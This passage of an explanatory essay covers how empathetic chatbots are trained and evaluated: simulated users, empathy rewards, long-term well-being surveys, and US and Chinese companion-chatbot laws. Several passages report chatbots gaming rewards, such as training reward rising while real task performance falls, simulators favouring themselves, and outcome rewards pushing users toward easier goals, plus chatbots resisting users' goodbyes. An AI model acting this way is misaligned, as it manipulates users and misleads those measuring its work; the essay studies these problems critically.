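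The study also shows how much the choice of simulator can affect a model's rank. As simulators, Qwen3-Max ranked itself third and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tenth, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked itself second and Qwen3-Max eleventh. Leaving out these self-ratings, the two simulators ranked the models very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.93), and their rankings correlated 0.82 and 0.70 with one based on more than 4,000 human judgements. People ranked two Gemini models highest, apparently because they liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

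Training on this score raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to 22.4 with the simulator used in training. With the other simulator, the gain was 40.3 points, about 90% as large. The gain shrank most for comforting people and building rapport, where success depends most on warmth. The human ranking covered the 15 existing models but not the newly trained ones.

A more basic concern is that two language models may make the same mistakes about how people behave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and lacked realistic frustration. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concluded that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluations. Both could be right, because ranking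 existing chatbots demands less of a simulator than training a chatbot against it.

In *LOGIGEN* (2026), chatbots learned service tasks with a simulated customer. When the customer behaved very predictably, the training reward stayed high, but performance on the real retail tasks peaked and then fell sharply. More varied customer behaviour largely prevented this. Neither of these problems has been demonstrated for emotional conversations, where frustration and unpredictability presumably matter even more.

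*MICA* (2026) relies even less on mood. It builds on *EMPA* (2026), which evaluates empathy over a whole conversation. It uses three numbers to represent a simulated person's unmet needs for understanding, shared feeling and active help, and the chatbot earns a reward when a reply brings these numbers closer to zero. If the needs are (3, 4, 0), their distance from zero is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A reply that fully meets the second need leaves (3, 0, 0), which reduces the distance by 2, to 3. The chatbot could earn a high reward even if Ruth ended the conversation in tears, but the reward still depends on a language model's judgment of what she needed.

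### Asking how people are doing later

None of these rewards depends on what happens to a real person after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, which differ greatly in cost.

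The easiest of these rewards to measure are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider someone else's perspective, or supporting her feelings without endorsing her conclusions. Researchers can score these features immediately, but would have to show that they predict outcomes that matter. Until then, they are handcrafted proxies, as counting question marks is, though more thoughtful.

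A more expensive option is a model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The developer can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. If the prediction falls from 0.4 to 0.3 after the chatbot asks a painful question, then rises to 0.7 after its next reply, the two replies earn −0.1 and 0.4. These add up to 0.3, the last prediction minus the first, so rewarding each reply helps assign credit without changing which conversation is best. But someone still has to choose the outcome, and the predictor can be wrong in the same ways as Meta's predictors of continued chatting.

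The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by their results, favouring those that led to less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after weeks of hearing it, the user may wish she had seen the truth sooner. Only a comparison over that whole period would penalise the chatbot.

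Such results are slow to collect and noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs about 15.7/*d*² answers per group. Detecting a 0.05 standard deviation improvement in well-being over a month would take about 6,300 answers per version of the chatbot. If one user in ten answers the survey, each version needs 63,000 users, which a large company can easily manage.

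Well-being is much more practical for choosing between versions than for training on single replies. If the month contained 500 replies and each contributed equally, one reply would account for 0.0001 standard deviations, and detecting that effect would take about 1.6 billion answers per group. Anderson and colleagues likewise suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

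The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. If a chatbot drives its unhappiest users away and they ignore the survey, the results will look better. Time spent with other people is less subjective, but measuring it means asking users about their private lives or tracking them. Anderson and colleagues accept the privacy objection and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who opt in.

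Later outcomes can also be gamed. A chatbot rewarded when users meet their goals could encourage easier goals, and one rewarded when users spend time with other people could push an exhausted user to go to a party. Nor does improved well-being show empathy, since a good tip about a job may improve someone's life even if the chatbot doesn't understand how she feels. This is hardly a problem for a company that wants to benefit its users, but the company should then say that it is measuring benefit.

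OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction and Meta's stated aim of well-being are steps in this direction, but neither is a measure of benefit.

### Legal limits on engagement

*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares two American laws that define companion chatbots by what they do. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. These unprompted questions are similar to the explorations that earn points on the three-part empathy scale, so training a chatbot for empathy can help bring it under New York's law.

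Neither definition depends on how long people chat. As signed, the California law requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't require them to measure dependence or well-being. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed that provision.

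China's internet regulator went further in draft measures on human-like AI that it published in December 2025. The draft forbids providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction. Providers must also show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and let users leave emotional companionship services easily, without obstruction. The exit rule would cover many of the replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

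The draft also tells providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service. Hours of use would be the easiest measure of dependence to compute, but a provider that used only that measure would often flag the wrong people, since the survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that heavy users fare better or worse depending on what they want from the app.
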